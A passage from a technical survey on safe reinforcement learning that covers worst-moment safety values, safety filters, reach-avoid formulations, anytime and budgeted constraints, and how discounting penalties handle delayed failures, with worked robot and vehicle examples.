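The sign of $V$ shows whether the agent can stay within the limit, and the size shows by how much. A value of −2 means that the agent can keep a margin of 2 forever. A value of +1 means that the agent can't avoid a breach or keep its peak below 1. The size is still useful then, because an agent that can't avoid a collision can choose the mildest one. A harm signal that is zero in all safe states, like that of Ganai and colleagues, still shows whether the agent can stay within the limit, but it gives every state in the safe set a value of zero, so it gives no warning as the agent nears the edge.

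Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, have the agent pursue reward inside the safe set and only try to reduce the breach outside it, because they consider it meaningless to pursue reward once a breach is inevitable. That makes sense when any breach is a disaster, but less sense for an aircraft that is about to fall a tenth of a mile short of its required separation and still has passengers to deliver.

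Designers need to agree on which breaches are worse than others, but not on how much worse. If they square the size of every breach, each positive safety value is squared too, but the best action in each state doesn't change, because a minimum or maximum depends only on order. This holds when outcomes are predictable or the designers assume the worst case, but not when they average over random outcomes. If harm is summed instead, squaring the size of each breach can reverse the ranking of two plans.

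The sizes matter again when one signal covers several kinds of harm. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm signal of a walking humanoid robot as the largest of three numbers, one each for balance, distance from obstacles and physical contact. Their units don't affect the safe set, because the signal is above zero whenever any of the three is. But if the robot has to either fall or hit someone, the units determine which it does. So the worst-moment criterion needs an exchange rate between harms too, but only once the agent has left the safe set.

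Chen and colleagues also learn the worst future harm under one fixed policy, rather than under the best policy. In their demonstrations, the robot's headlight turns red when this value first predicts a breach, ideally some time before the robot falls. A positive value means only that the fixed policy will fail, and a better policy might still recover.

### From a value to a safety filter

A *safety filter* uses the safety value to check an agent's actions while it works. It has three parts. The *monitor* works out whether a proposed action would leave the safe set, the *fallback policy* supplies a safe action, and the *switching rule* decides which of the two actions the agent carries out. With $s'_{\text{task}}$ for the state that the proposed action leads to, the simplest filter is

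$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(s'_{\text{task}}) \le 0, \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action whose next state has the lowest safety value.

Suppose the robot's task policy always proposes to keep rolling. At 5 metres the filter allows this, because the next state has a value of −2. At 4 metres the next state would have a value of +1, so the filter brakes. A monitor that checked only the harm signal would allow the robot to keep rolling at 4, 3 and 2 metres, since each next state is still within the limit. It would first intervene at 1 metre, when it is too late for braking to help.

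The filter works indefinitely because a safe state always has a safe successor. If $V(s)$ is at most zero, the Bellman equation implies that $\min_a V(s')$ is also at most zero, so at least one action leads to another safe state. The fallback policy picks such an action, and the same argument applies at the next step. This guarantee depends on the agent starting inside the safe set and on the values being correct.

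According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters intervene in this all-or-nothing way. One drawback is chattering, in which the task policy keeps steering toward the edge, the filter keeps switching on and off, and the machine jerks back and forth. Wang and colleagues compare this with filters built on *control barrier functions*, which limit how fast the agent may approach the edge. Among the actions that respect this limit, such a filter looks for the one closest to the proposed action, so its corrections are smoother. However, its safe set is usually smaller, because many functions qualify as barriers and most of them rule out some states from which the agent could have stayed safe.

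Filters aren't limited to vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes the same three parts for checking what an AI system outputs to people.

### Why repeating the update can fail

For discounted cost, an algorithm can start from any guess and repeat the Bellman update until it converges. The safety Bellman equation does not allow this. Take the parked robot, whose only next state is the one it is already in. Its equation is

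$$V = \max\{-2,\; V\}.$$

The correct value, −2, solves it. So does 5, and so does every other number at or above −2. If one guess is −2 and another is 5, the update leaves both unchanged, so the gap of 7 never shrinks. The safety update is therefore not a contraction. (The table avoids the problem by taking the values of the two resting states from the definition instead of the equation.)

A wrong solution to the equation can make a dangerous action seem best. If the parked robot has a value of 5 and the other states at 3 metres or closer keep their correct values, braking at 4 metres appears to lead to 5 and rolling on to +1, so rolling into the door seems better. The values at 4 and 5 metres both become +1, and the equation holds in every state, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu,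 Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use an extreme case to prove that the update does not contract. They give every state the same value, and the equation holds everywhere as long as that value is at or above the largest harm signal in any state.

When engineers have a model of the system, they can avoid this by starting from $V = h$. After $n$ updates, the guess in each state is the best achievable worst moment over the next $n$ steps. For the robot, three updates give the correct table. Starting lower would also work, because the update raises guesses that are too low, but it may never lower a guess that is too high.

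Akametalu and colleagues note that this restriction prevents engineers from reusing the solution for one vehicle as the starting guess for a similar one, which would often save time. The restriction is a bigger problem for agents that learn from experience, because a neural network starts with arbitrary guesses and makes new errors as it trains, and any error that overstates the danger might persist. The usual remedy is to add a discount to the equation, which restores the contraction but changes the values.

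### From an equation to learned values

*The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost* (Barron and Ishii, 1989) covers continuous time, where the equation takes a different form. At each state, either the worst moment is now and $V$ equals $h$, or it lies ahead and $V$ stays constant as the agent follows the best course toward it. The robot's value stays at −2 as it moves from 5 metres to 4 and then comes to rest, and equals $h$ only once it has parked. The solution can have kinks where one case changes to the other, so ordinary derivatives may not exist everywhere, and mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution called a viscosity solution.

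Peak-minimising problems remained difficult to handle with standard software. Molina, Rapaport and Ramirez (2022) explain in *Equivalent formulations of optimal control problems with maximum cost and applications* that the usual methods of optimal control are designed for a cost that accumulates over time or depends on the final state, and a maximum fits neither form. Writing more than thirty years after Barron and Ishii, they knew of no practical numerical tool for such problems comparable to those for standard ones.

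Engineers took a more specialised route to verifying safety. Mitchell and colleagues returned to the game between two aircraft and gave the pursuer a fixed length of time to force a loss of separation. Standard theory covered games that depend only on where the aircraft are at the end, so it would not detect a breach if an aircraft flew into the danger zone and out again before then. They therefore allowed the pursuer to freeze the motion at any moment. Once an aircraft enters the zone, the pursuer can keep it there, so the final state is enough to determine whether a breach occurred at any time. They checked their results against a collision problem with a known exact solution and released the software, which was fast for systems with up to three state variables and slow for those with four or five.

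Akametalu and colleagues then found a discounted version that contracts. Fisac and colleagues used a similar change in the learning method they published in 2019, and checked the learned values against exact and grid-based solutions. Wang and colleagues recommend grids when the system has few state variables and known equations of motion, and reinforcement learning when engineers can only run the system or a simulator and watch what happens.

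### Reaching a goal without a breach on the way

Many tasks require an agent to reach a goal while staying within a limit. A *reach-avoid problem* is the problem of determining whether the agent can reach the goal without breaching the limit on the way. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) developed a general method for such problems when an opponent can interfere, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) adapted reinforcement learning to them.

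Let $\ell(s)$ be a number that is at most zero when the agent is at the goal and grows with its distance from it. If the agent reaches the goal at step $\tau$, its score is the larger of $\ell$ at that step and the worst $h$ up to then. The agent chooses both its actions and the step $\tau$ to make this score as low as possible. The resulting value $R$ satisfies

$$R(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_a R(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

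The inner minimum lets the agent either count its present distance from the goal or continue. The outer maximum ensures that reaching the goal later can't cancel a breach on the way. The agent can succeed exactly when $R(s)$ is at most zero.

Checking separately whether an agent can reach its goal and whether it can stay within its safety limit doesn't show whether it can do both. For example, suppose a pit lies between a robot and its charger, with no way round. The robot can stay safe by not moving, and it could reach the charger by driving through the pit, but it can't reach the charger safely.

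The opposite mismatch is less obvious and arises because the reach-avoid criterion ignores everything that happens after the robot reaches its goal. Suppose the robot on the wet floor has to scan a label at the 2-metre mark, and let $\ell$ be its distance from the mark. If it brakes at 4 metres, it stops a metre short of the mark and stays there, so $R$ is 1. If it rolls on, it reaches the mark within its limit, so $R$ is 0. The criterion therefore ranks rolling on above braking, even though the robot hits the door two steps later.

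Hsu and colleagues regard this as an advantage for rules about what must come first, such as a requirement that a car be visible to crossing traffic before it enters a junction. But an agent that keeps operating after it arrives needs a goal inside the safe set, such as a parking place. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends both the values and the filters to instructions with several stages. Its monitor takes the agent's whole history as input, because whether the agent can still comply may depend on what it has already done.

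### Can a safe agent still be useful?

The main objection to the worst-moment criterion is that it does not distinguish useful from useless behaviour once an agent is safe. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving. In some cases the criterion favours inactivity, because an agent trained only to minimise its worst moment keeps as far from the limit as it can. A delivery van trained this way might find the emptiest corner of a car park and stay there. Adding a goal to the objective helps when the task has a clear end, but many tasks, such as driving a taxi all day, don't.

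The standard reply is to use the safety value in a filter and train the agent on its task reward. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not reduce reward compared with the best policy that is always safe. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which passes every action that stays in the safe set and replaces every action that doesn't. The filter acts as part of the agent's environment and leaves all safe behaviour, and only safe behaviour, available. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original one. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, and the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whereas a budget enforced by a Lagrange multiplier doesn't provide that guarantee.

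Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as it could inside a square wall. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and safety values, then built two filters from them. The first filter relied on the learned values. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a complete stop.

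Over five training runs per task, the car with the simulating filter never hit anything or crossed the wall. The other filter let some violations through because the learned values contained errors, but it allowed fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. One of those used a cost budget, and the other ended the episode at the first violation. Both filtered cars earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the car with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned clearly more reward, perhaps because it spent less time on driving that would have ended at the wall.

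This is good evidence that safety filters don't have to make agents overly cautious, but the conditions were favourable. The obstacles never moved, so stopping was always safe, unlike on a motorway. The theorem also requires the world's rules to stay the same and the agent to train with the filter in place. If engineers add a filter to a finished policy, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, and the agent may switch rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe region instead of finding another route. The theorem compares the agent only with other safe agents, so if touching the glass door earned 10 points and parking earned 4, the filtered robot would get 4.

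The reply works, but it limits the worst-moment criterion to deciding which actions are allowed. A second objective, usually a discounted sum of rewards, decides among them. This arrangement has a weakness similar to that of a harm budget, which the best policy tends to use up. An agent that gains reward near the edge of the safe set will learn to work there, because the filter treats margins of 0.01 and 100 alike. Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive filter available, which is right if the safety values are exact. If the values are learned, a small error does the most damage when the agent is at the edge. Designers can require $V$ to stay below −0.5, say, instead of 0, but the filter then blocks some safe actions, and the agent may get less reward than the best safe policy would.

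## When the two criteria agree, and how to turn one into the other

A perfect safety filter and a cost budget of zero allow the same behaviour. Costs are never negative, so they can't cancel out, and a total of zero means that every cost is zero, including the largest. The reverse holds too: if the largest cost is zero, so is the total. In symbols, for any $\gamma$ above zero,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t c_t = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_t c_t = 0 .$$

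This still holds with discounting, because discounting shrinks a late cost without making it zero. It also holds when outcomes are random, because an average of non-negative totals is zero only if the total is zero with probability 1. But the rule requires non-negative costs. The harm signal $h$ can be negative, so if we summed it directly, a breach of +1 and a margin of −1 would add up to zero.

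The criteria therefore disagree only when designers tolerate some harm. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) use the agreement at zero harm in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Inside the safe set, their agent maximises reward while keeping total harm at zero, which is the same as never breaching the limit. Outside it, the agent minimises the discounted sum of harm instead of the worst moment. They argue that the worst moment is a weak training signal, because an improvement anywhere else on the trajectory leaves it unchanged. They also prove that, in a world without chance and with a discount factor close enough to 1, their agent gets back into the safe set whenever it can, which minimising the worst moment doesn't guarantee.

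### Failing steps and failed episodes

Suppose that every step in breach costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The sum over an episode is then the number of failing steps, $N$, and the maximum is 1 if the agent ever fails and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over episodes, the sum becomes the expected number of failing steps and the maximum becomes the probability of ever failing. An episode with a failure has at least one failing step, so

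$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The probability of at least one failure can be far below the expected number of failures. In episodes of 100 steps, one policy might fail at every step in 1 percent of episodes and never in the rest, while another fails exactly once in every episode. Both have an expected count of 1, so a summed criterion can't separate them, but their probabilities of failing at least once are 1 percent and 100 percent.

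The ratio between the two sides is the average number of failing steps in episodes that contain a failure. If the first failure ends the episode, as a crash might, the ratio is 1 and the criteria agree again.

Designers can use the inequality to enforce one limit through the other. Wachi and colleagues say that a direct limit on the probability of ever failing is hard to solve for, and report that earlier work on space exploration limited the expected count instead. A policy with an expected count of at most 0.01 has at most a 1 percent chance of failing. But this limit can be much stricter than the designers intended. If a typical failure lasts 20 steps, a limit of 0.01 allows a failure in one episode in 2,000 rather than one in 100.

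The inequality also requires an undiscounted count. With discounting, the chance of failure can exceed the budget, as it did in the example from Massiani and colleagues.

### Why the order of averaging matters

When costs can take more than two values, chance causes a subtler problem for the worst-moment criterion. Suppose $h$ is 0 now and will be +1 or −1 at the next and final step, with even odds. The worst moment is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so its expected value is 0.5. A recursion that averages over the next states before taking the maximum gives

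$$\max\big\{0,\; \tfrac12(+1) + \tfrac12(-1)\big\} = 0.$$

A safety filter that treats values up to zero as safe would accept this state, even though it leads to a breach half the time.

Taking the maximum before the average at each step gives the right answer here only because the example is so short. It fails if we add a step in between, with $h$ at −1, so that the coin toss comes one step later. The value of the middle state is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The value of the first state is the larger of its own $h$, which is 0, and the value of the middle state, so it is also 0. The true answer is still 0.5, but the recursion misses it because the two outcomes cancel in the value of the middle state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) proves that the recursion can understate the expected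 worst moment but never overstate it.

Several published equations have this limitation. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) identify it in work on maximising a peak reward and in safety research, including the methods of Fisac and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues from the previous section. These methods are correct when each action has one predictable result. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the next state as a random draw, but its proof follows a single trajectory, where there is nothing to average. An algorithm that learns from such an equation in a noisy world averages at every step, so its value is only a lower bound on the expected worst moment. The survey by Ganai and colleagues calls this value the expected maximum cost, but the true expected maximum can be higher.

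The error can change which action looks best. Veviurko and colleagues give an example with rewards, and the same numbers work as harms. Suppose an agent is about to do harm 6 and must then choose between a gamble, which brings harm 12 or 0, and a steadier option, which brings 9 or 7, each at even odds. Counting the 6, the gamble's worst moment is 12 or 6, an average of 9, while the steadier option's is 9 or 7, an average of 8. The recursion averages the later harms before comparing them with the 6, so it values the gamble at 6 and the steadier option at 8. An agent that uses it therefore picks the gamble, even though the gamble's worst moment is more harmful on average.

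The order stops mattering if the signal is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. In their 2023 paper, Ganai and colleagues use

$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is in breach}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi(s')\big\},$$

which averages before taking the maximum and is still exact. If the agent is in breach now, the maximum is 1 whatever follows. If it isn't, the first term is 0 and the maximum has no effect, because $\phi$ is never negative. The value $\phi(s)$ is the probability of ever failing from $s$. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, compute the probability of never failing in a similar way. They label each state 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and take the expected product of the labels along the trajectory.

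This probability ignores how bad a breach is, but it is more useful for a filter than a correctly computed average of $h$. If $h$ at the worst moment is −3 in nine episodes out of ten and +10 in the other, the average is −1.7, which looks safe even though the agent fails in a tenth of its episodes.

### Carrying the worst harm so far

To compute the expected worst moment exactly, designers can add the worst harm so far, $m$, to what the agent treats as its state. This is a form of *state augmentation*. The Bellman equation becomes

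$$J(s, m) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[J(s', \max\{m, h(s')\})\big],$$

and at the end of the episode $J$ equals $m$. The recursion now takes every maximum along an actual course of events and averages only final results, so nothing cancels too early. In the coin-toss example $m$ starts at 0 and ends at 1 or 0, which gives 0.5 however many steps come before the toss.

The record is necessary because the best action can depend on the past. The gamble has the lower expected worst moment if $m$ is below 4, and the steadier option does if $m$ is between 4 and 12. Above 12 they tie, since neither can make the worst moment any worse. A policy that depends only on the present situation has to choose the same way in all these cases.

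Under a worst-moment measure, once the agent has done harm 20, further steps with harm up to 20 add nothing to its score. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may then circle forever to avoid a single step with higher harm on the way to its goal. To prevent this, they add a counter of the steps remaining and a large penalty for running out. In their test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid where most steps had harm 20 and the two gateways had harm 30 and 90, and it took the gateway with harm 30. They then used a cumulative measure to choose among policies whose expected worst moments were equal or nearly so, which discourages unnecessary steps.

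With harms of 20, 30 and 90, the record $m$ has four possible values, counting zero at the start, and the counter has 201 because the time limit was 200 steps. Adding both multiplies the number of states by about 800. If the harm signal can take any value, $m$ can too, and designers have to round it or have a neural network learn how a state's value varies with $m$.

Recording the running maximum also helps designers who care about more than the average. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) averages the worst moment over only the worst few percent of outcomes. This quantity generally has no recursion over the original states alone, but it can be computed once the running maximum is added to them. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) warns of the extra computation, and adds that the best policy then depends on where the agent starts and how averse to risk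 the designers are.

Another approach uses the record to turn the maximum into a sum. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, charge the agent only when it exceeds its previous worst:

$$D_t = \max\{c_t - m_t,\; 0\}.$$

If the costs are 2, 1, 5, 3 and 6, the charges are 2, 0, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 6, the largest cost. Methods built for sums can therefore limit the expected worst moment, as long as they don't discount the charges. When every breach has a cost of 1, only the first breach adds a charge, and the record needs one bit to store whether the agent has failed yet. The expected total then equals the probability of ever failing. In a small, known world, designers can double the number of states and then limit that probability with the linear program for ordinary budgets. This avoids the excess caution of counting every failing step.

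Zhao and colleagues started with a limit on the expected cost at each step. This is weaker than a limit on the expected worst moment, as the earlier example of a harm of 10 at either step 1 or step 2 shows. They replaced the per-step limits with a single limit on the expected worst moment, partly because the per-step limits required too much computation over long episodes.

They tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting obstacles. When every method's limit was set to zero, theirs came close to zero cost on most tasks, while rivals that limited a discounted sum did not. Since a limit of zero allows the same policies under either criterion, the difference must come from how well each algorithm learns. The measures themselves diverged on the humanoid robot, where the method had the lowest cost per step of any tested but a higher total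 per episode than several rivals, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

The conversion makes learning harder in one respect, because all remaining charges are zero after the worst moment of an episode, so most of the examples from which the algorithm learns its values are zeros. Zhao and colleagues discarded some of the zeros to balance the data, which improved both reward and safety on a drone task. Their guarantee covers only the expected worst moment, so a deployed robot can still breach its limits.

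### Carrying the budget left

The conversion also works in the other direction. Let $\eta_t$ be the budget left before step $t$, starting at the full budget $b$. After each cost it becomes

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma$ expresses it in the next step's units, because a cost at that step is discounted by $\gamma$. For example, an agent with a budget of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$ can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever, because its budget after each step is $(10 - 1)/0.9 = 10$.

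Wachi and colleagues prove that a trajectory's total cost stays within the budget exactly when no single cost $c_t$ exceeds $\eta_t$, the budget left at that step. So if designers add $\eta_t$ to the state and use $c_t - \eta_t$ as the harm signal, a limit on the sum becomes a worst-moment limit.

*Saute RL* (2022) builds a training method on this record. Once the budget runs out, an infinite penalty replaces the ordinary objective. The enlarged problem still has a standard Bellman equation, so many existing algorithms can train an agent on it. If the designers draw the starting budget at random in each training episode, the agent learns one policy that works for a range of budgets.

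The method requires every episode, not just the average, to stay within the budget with probability 1. The earlier policy that mixed cautious and reckless episodes would break this rule whenever a reckless episode went over budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that the record helps with both kinds of limit, and automatically adjusts the starting budget to reduce violations during training.

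Including the remaining budget in the state can also reveal the lowest possible cost of a task. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the agent a starting budget and subtracts each cost from it. The agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal safely without exceeding the budget. This is a reach-avoid problem in the larger state space, and the smallest starting budget that lets the agent succeed is the lowest total cost.

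### Capping the running total

An *anytime constraint* requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment, in every possible episode:

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t} c_i \le b \;\text{ for every } t\Big) = 1.$$

When costs are non-negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at the end is enough. But *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) also allows negative costs, such as refuelling. If a car with a 50-litre tank burns 60 litres and then takes on 30, its final total is 30, which is within the limit, but it would have run out of fuel before refuelling. An anytime constraint rules this out by requiring the running total to stay within the limit at every step, which applies the worst-moment criterion to a cumulative quantity.

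McMahan and Zhu show that an agent can do arbitrarily badly under such a constraint if it doesn't remember how much harm it has caused. Suppose the limit on total harm is 1, and the first step causes 0 or 1 unit of harm at even odds. At the second step the agent can do nothing, or take an action that causes 1 unit of harm and earns 1,000. An agent that remembers the first step takes the action only if that step caused no harm, and earns 500 on average. An agent that doesn't remember can never take the action, because the total might reach 2, so it earns nothing.

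The memory makes the best policy hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding it is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

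The difficulty depends heavily on how finely the costs are measured. Over 100 steps with whole-number costs from 0 to 10, the running total can take at most 1,001 values, which an algorithm can easily track. If the costs have many digits, every combination of choices can produce a different total, and 100 yes-or-no choices have about $10^{30}$ combinations. McMahan and Zhu give an algorithm that is efficient for coarsely measured costs. For other cases, they round the running total, which lets the agent exceed the budget slightly without losing any reward. If the budget is a safety limit, designers can set it a little lower to compensate, though the agent may then earn less reward.

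McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of approximation to several other limits, including one on the probability of exceeding a budget. It also shows that its guarantees are the best possible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A budget on the average avoids all this, because linear programming can solve the resulting problem. This works partly because the agent can randomise between exceeding the budget and staying under it. Under an anytime constraint, every possible outcome has to stay within the budget, so, as McMahan and Zhu prove, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one.

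### Safe sets that depend on a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend safe sets to budgets. They compute $V_C(s)$, the lowest expected total cost any policy can achieve from state $s$, ignoring reward. A state is safe for a budget $\delta$ if $V_C(s) \le \delta$. An action is allowed if its immediate cost plus the lowest expected cost afterwards is at most $\delta$. With a budget of zero, the safe states are those from which the agent can avoid all cost forever, which is the ordinary safe set.

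The agent's budget has to change as it acts. Subtracting each cost works when every action has a predictable result, but can fail when outcomes are random. For example, suppose there is no discounting and an agent with a budget of 1 takes an action that costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. The agent can avoid all further cost from the good state, but will incur at least 2 from the bad one. The lowest expected cost is therefore 1, so the action is allowed. Subtracting the action's zero cost leaves a budget of 1 in both states. No action fits that budget in the bad state, and the agent may spend the whole 1 in the good state. Even if it keeps the cost in the bad state to 2, its expected cost can then reach 1.5, which exceeds the original budget.

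Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to

$$\delta' = V_C(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the lowest expected total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the example, $\delta$ and $Q_C$ are both 1, so the agent gets a budget of 2 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. The average is 1, as intended. Good luck no longer frees up money to spend, because the plan already counted on it to pay for bad luck.

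Any policy that takes only allowed actions then meets the original budget on average, though the rule may exclude some policies that would also have met the budget. In a small grid world, the resulting reward matched the optimum when movements were deterministic and was slightly lower when they were noisy. The method avoids the unstable multiplier updates of Lagrangian training because it learns the costs separately from the reward.

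Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method on 38 benchmark tasks in which agents learned only from recorded data. Its average cost was within budget on all 38, and it outperformed every competing method on 16. But these results are averages over several runs and budgets, and on some tasks the spread was wide enough that individual runs probably exceeded the budget.

A test on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait shows that a budget on average cost is far from a prohibition. The agent learned from about two years of recorded voyages and incurred a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In crowded scenarios, its rate of close encounters was 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for the human captains, and it reached its destination 88 percent of the time. The three rival methods had lower rates of close encounters, from 11 to 23 percent, but reached their destinations less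 often, and one never arrived. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and couldn't react to the agent, so the rates might differ at sea.

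## Discounting and harm that comes late

Of the three plans in the opening example, Plan C did the largest single harm but still scored best under discounting because the harm came late. A larger penalty can correct this, but the size needed grows exponentially with the delay. The worst-moment criterion can have the same problem. Its Bellman equation has no discount, but methods for learning safety values from experience usually add one to make the equation contract, which gives late failures too little weight in much the same way.

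### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out a sufficient penalty for agents whose actions have predictable results. Their example of an irrecoverable state is a car going too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. They assume failure follows within $H$ steps of entering any such state, whatever the agent does. For the car, $H$ is at most the time it takes to stop.

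Let the reward at each step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Once the agent fails, it stays failed and loses $C$ at every step from then on. The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. Earning $r_{\max}$ at every step forever would be worth $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn that much per step for $H$ steps at best. From then on it gets $-C$ instead of $r_{\max}$, a loss of $r_{\max}+C$ per step that discounting shrinks by $\gamma^H$. The best total it can hope for is therefore

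$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^H\,(r_{\max}+C)}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it earns only the minimum at every step, its total is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is large enough if the first total is below the second, which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

Above this threshold, the best policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available. For rewards between 0 and 1, the thresholds are as follows. Each one-off figure, $C/(1-\gamma)$, is the single penalty at the moment of failure that has the same effect.

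| Delay $H$ | Per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ | One-off, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Per step, $\gamma = 0.999$ | One-off, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 0.1 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 1.7 | 1,720 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, multiplying a large penalty by ten offsets the discounting from only about 229 more steps of delay. If the agent could put off an inevitable failure indefinitely, no finite penalty would be enough.

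The threshold has to cover the worst case, in which the unsafe route earns the maximum reward and the safe one the minimum. A smaller penalty is enough if the safe route earns nearly as much. But even if the safe route earns 0.9 per step and the unsafe one 1, a delay of 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 2,300 per step.

Discounting causes a deeper problem when failure is a matter of chance. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action has a risk of failure below $p$, while an unsafe one leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The penalty they derive exists only if $q\gamma^H > p$. They remark that $q$ can't exceed $p$, and if so, the condition can't be met. To see why this matters, suppose that a safe action brings a risk of just under $p$ immediately, and an unsafe one brings a risk of $p$ a thousand steps later. Discounting favors the unsafe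 action, and a larger penalty increases its advantage. The extension can still work when unsafe actions are much riskier than safe ones. If safe actions have a risk below 1 percent and unsafe ones at least 50 percent, a large enough penalty works at $\gamma = 0.99$ for delays of up to 389 steps.

### A test on robots that fail quickly

Thomas and colleagues built a training method around the formula. After each episode, the agent recomputes $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards it has seen. The designers specify which states count as failures, but not which are irrecoverable, because that depends on how the robot moves. The agent learns several models of its own dynamics and uses them to simulate $H$ steps ahead from states it has visited, so it can learn about a failure before it happens. A longer simulation would reveal slower failures, but the models' errors compound at every step.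 The researchers tried 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout with $\gamma = 0.99$.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid failed by falling over, and a running cheetah failed if its head touched the ground. Over five training runs per robot, the method earned similar or higher rewards than four rival safety methods, with far fewer failures. A version with no penalty also learned quickly but failed more often. When they set $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer failures and slower learning.

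This is good evidence that penalties work when failure comes quickly, but it barely tests how discounting affects late harm, since a penalty ten steps ahead keeps 90 percent of its weight. The rival methods discounted later failures much more heavily. They estimated the risk of failure with a separate discount factor of 0.5 or 0.6, which gives a failure that is sure to happen ten steps ahead a weight of at most 0.6 percent. Thomas and colleagues chose those values by tuning one of the rivals and then used them for the other three, so part of the difference in failures may come from the discount.

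### Does a large enough penalty always exist?

The proof by Massiani and colleagues that penalties work for a harm budget of zero also assumes that actions have predictable results and that there is an upper limit on the time between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty, applied once at failure, above which every optimal policy is safe and gets as much reward as the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further doesn't affect an agent that stays in the safe set, because it never incurs the penalty.

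They illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, where it can rest for free. If it drives off the near edge, it falls for $T$ seconds and breaks. The reward is deliberately bad, since it also pays the robot 1 point per second while it falls. Time is continuous here, so a reward $t$ seconds ahead has a weight of $e^{-t/\tau}$, and a larger $\tau$ means a more patient agent. If crossing the whole shelf takes five seconds, the penalty for breaking has to exceed

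$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-5/\tau}\right)e^{T/\tau} - \tau.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the required penalty is 4.4 for a one-second fall, 295 for a five-second fall and about 44,000 for a ten-second fall. The formula is exact for this robot, so it would go over the edge if the penalty were any smaller.

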